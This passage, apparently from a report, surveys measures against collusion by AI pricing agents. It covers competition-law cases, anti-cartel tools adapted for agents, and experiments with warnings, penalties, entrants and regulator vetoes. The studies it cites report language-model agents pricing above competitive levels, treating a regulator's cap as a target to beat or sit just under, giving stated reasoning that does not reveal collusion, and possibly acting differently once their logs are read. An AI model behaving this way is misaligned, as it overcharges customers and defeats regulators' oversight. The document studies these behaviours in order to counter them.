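Competition law restricts messages mainly by their subject. Kai-Uwe Kühn argued in 2001 that authorities should concentrate on talk about future plans. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission can treat the exchange of pricing intentions as an infringement without proving its effects.

The Commission had already applied similar reasoning to container shipping, in a case described in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026). Shipping companies were signalling future price increases through public announcements. The Commission did not fine them, but it made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

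Those announcements were harmful even though they were public, because a customer who reads that every carrier plans to raise its price can do little about it. The remedy also has a drawback, since customers lose advance notice of increases that would have happened anyway. Limiting the remedy to non-binding announcements reduces this problem. A price that the seller has to honour is not cheap talk, and customers can plan around it.

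The best-known US settlement on pricing software is with RealPage, whose product recommends rents to landlords who often compete with each other. *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, a commentary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, lists the Justice Department's consent decree with RealPage among the places where competition law for AI agents is taking shape. The terms the department proposed in November 2025 bar the software from using competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only once the data is at least a year old.

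These terms restrict what a shared pricing service may learn from competing clients, which a ban on messages between the clients would not do. They still allow the clients to use the same model. In Cao and Hu's account, a shared model drifts towards high prices because its provider retrains it on all its clients' results, and retraining it on year-old results would delay that drift but not end it.

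Antitrust law is harder to apply to agents that signal only through their prices. Lexgo, a legal news site, notes that it is hard to distinguish lawful parallel conduct from illegal price signalling. It also warns that an AI system told to prioritize profit may collude even if its instructions tell it to obey antitrust law.

### Measures borrowed from human cartels

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that people use against cartels into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents:

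| Measure | Among people | For AI agents | Evidence on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans from tenders | Penalties in the reward, loss of tools or channels | Penalties tested on pricing programs |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first to confess | A guarantee for the first to undercut | Theory only |
| Monitoring | Audits, statistical screening of bids | Logs, overseer agents, random audits | A few tests, with mixed results |
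| Market design | Sealed bids, limits on announcements | Delayed data, different models | Different models tested |
| Governance | Staff rotation, outside monitors | Staged release, rotating models, shutdown | Mostly proposals |

The main evidence for sanctions is a simulation by Chica and others of competing platforms run by Q-learners. A platform paid a penalty when its price exceeded the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Two platforms that always charged the same price would never trigger this rule, so it presumably works by penalising the platform that raises its price first. Idowu and colleagues suggest another sanction, which is to take away an agent's communication channel after it has colluded. The five-character cap in the double auction was a sanction of this kind.

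Leniency has a strong record against human cartels. In the European trucks case, MAN reported the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other manufacturers paid €2.93 billion between them. An agent that has learned high prices by trial and error has nothing comparable to confess, so Banerjee's version for pricing programs rewards undercutting instead. The first agent to undercut receives a revenue guarantee, which pays out only if the others respond by cutting their own prices.

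For the two sellers with profits of 15, 10, 5 and 0, suppose the guarantee keeps the undercutter's profit at 10 during a price war. Undercutting then earns 15 now and 10 in every later period, which is more than the 10 per period from keeping prices high, however patient the seller is. Both sellers cut their prices at once, and in theory the regulator never has to pay. However, a program that learns only from experience might respond only after some payments had been made. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents could take turns colluding and reporting to collect the reward.

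Sanctions and leniency both need agents with stable identities, because otherwise a firm can replace a penalised model with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record. Restricting messages can also interfere with the other measures, since an agent that can't communicate may be unable to report collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) studies governance by public rules among language-model agents in markets where sellers choose quantities.

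### A warning, a penalty and a new competitor

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three measures on pairs of agents that could not send messages. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and set prices for 300 periods in the market with a competitive price of about $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.92. Garra used Fish and colleagues' two sets of instructions, one stressing profit and the other mentioning that lower prices increase sales.

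The first measure was a warning in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market. The second reduced a seller's profit by its expected damages, calculated as its accumulated overcharge multiplied by a probability of detection that depended on the market's average price. The agents saw their reduced profits but not the rule. The third added a competitor that charged random prices centred on $1.47, which lowers the competitive price for the two agents to about $1.38.

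| Measure | Average price, profit wording | Average price, sales wording | Runs above the competitive price (profit, sales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | 7 of 7, 2 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | 6 of 7, 4 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | 3 of 7, 2 of 7 |
| Random entrant | $1.33 | $1.29 | 0 of 7, 0 of 7 |

The prices are averages over the last 50 periods. With the profit wording, the warning removed 57 per cent of the excess over the competitive price and the damages removed 86 per cent. With the sales wording, the average price rose slightly after the warning, so the warning may have had no effect. By contrast, Keppo and colleagues' instruction not to collude pushed most GPT-5-mini agents' prices almost down to cost. The effect of a sentence in the prompt therefore seems to depend heavily on its wording and on the model.

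The design of the penalty follows a 2005 model by Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine leaves a cartel's long-run price unchanged, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. A simple version for the two sellers shows how a penalty tied to high prices works. If each expects to pay f in every period in which both charge the high price, colluding earns 10 − f per period and the condition for collusion becomes

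$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{5+f}{10}.$$

A charge of 3 raises the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion from 0.5 to 0.8, and with a charge of 5 no discount factor below 1 is enough. This condition is the same whether or not the sellers can talk.

In Garra's experiment, the penalty took less than 5 per cent of gross profit on average in the last 50 periods, even with the profit wording. A search of the agents' plans found no clear sign that they had recognised the regulator. The rule needs a competitive price as a benchmark. Garra could calculate one from the demand formula, but a real regulator would have to estimate it and might punish sellers whose costs had simply gone up.

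The entrant had the largest effect, but it is the hardest measure to copy because someone has to run a real business that sells goods. Part of the effect is ordinary competition. With the profit wording, the average price fell by about 40 cents, while the competitive price fell by about 9 cents. The agents' prices ended up below even this lower competitive price, which suggests that the random prices disrupted more than their collusion.

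Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from one model, with seven runs per cell. The reported significance tests compare the two wordings under each measure but not the measures with one another, so the ranking of the measures is based only on the averages.

### Oversight that works on one model and not another

Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, had a regulator intervene while pairs of agents were setting prices. It either only logged what they did, asked an agent once to revise its price, or vetoed the price. The best choice depended on the model:

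- Claude Sonnet 4 moved to the competitive benchmark under the veto.
- DeepSeek-Chat V3 moved past the benchmark when it had to revise its prices.
- GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the benchmark whatever the regulator did. The veto had an estimated effect of −0.89 on the study's index of supracompetitive pricing, and revision −0.46.

The agents' private notes suggest why. DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated the regulator's cap as a target to exceed, and GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a limit to stay just below. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about the capped price as if it had discovered that price in the market. If a cap is above the competitive price, an agent that stays just below it follows the rule but still overcharges customers. The cap might also give two such sellers a price to coordinate on.

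Anto and Vazquez also compared the agents' private notes, the reasons the agents gave the regulator, and a standard form in which the agents disclosed their own conduct. The form was the clearest of the three, but none reliably showed how an agent had understood the rule. An agent can also describe accurately how it reacts to its rivals without writing anything that looks like a plan to collude. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, GPT-5's stated reasoning matched its pricing behaviour more closely than any other model's did in markets with three sellers, but its prices were still above the competitive level.

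This favours judging agents by the prices they set. Keppo and colleagues note that enforcement against tacit collusion among people also targets conduct, because nobody can verify how executives reason.

### Which measure affects which kind of collusion

Limiting messages, publishing them and using different models each affect different kinds of collusion:

| How the agents collude | Limiting messages | Making messages public | Using different models |
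|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing visible price cuts | No effect | No effect | Sometimes disrupts it |
| Agreeing on a plan | Helps most before they have agreed | Helps if a reader can intervene | Not yet tested |
| Matching sales reports | Must block even one-bit reports | Little effect | Not yet tested |
| Following private recommendations | Must block very short messages | Removes the gain from secrecy | Not yet tested |
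| Following one shared model | No effect | No effect | Weakens the common source |

Penalties on high prices can reduce collusion however the agents arrange it, because they make it less profitable. Like using different models, they don't restrict the agents' legitimate messages. But they require a benchmark for competitive prices, which is hardest to find in new markets where nobody knows what those prices would be.

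Using different models adds little burden where each firm picks its own, but it is not enough to prevent collusion, since two sizes of the same model still colluded in Keppo and colleagues' study. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that giving agents less information about rivals' prices does not automatically make them competitive either, and that the same model can produce competitive prices in one deployment and high prices in another. It recommends testing the whole system, including its memory and the data it receives, and logging all of these together with the prices.

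Closing a channel can also reduce the evidence of collusion. American courts usually look for communication between firms, so agents that reach high prices without messages leave less evidence. Where agents collude by punishing visible price cuts, a ban on messages could leave prices unchanged and make the collusion harder to prove. An open channel with complete logs avoids this, but someone has to read the logs, and the agents may behave differently once they learn that the logs are being read.

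Who can apply these measures depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A firm that runs all the agents can close a channel, change the models or alter the rewards itself. A marketplace can impose logging and penalties on its members, but it may not see messages they exchange elsewhere. On the open internet, a firm can restrict only its own agents, and a seller that stops colluding on its own still faces rivals that collude.
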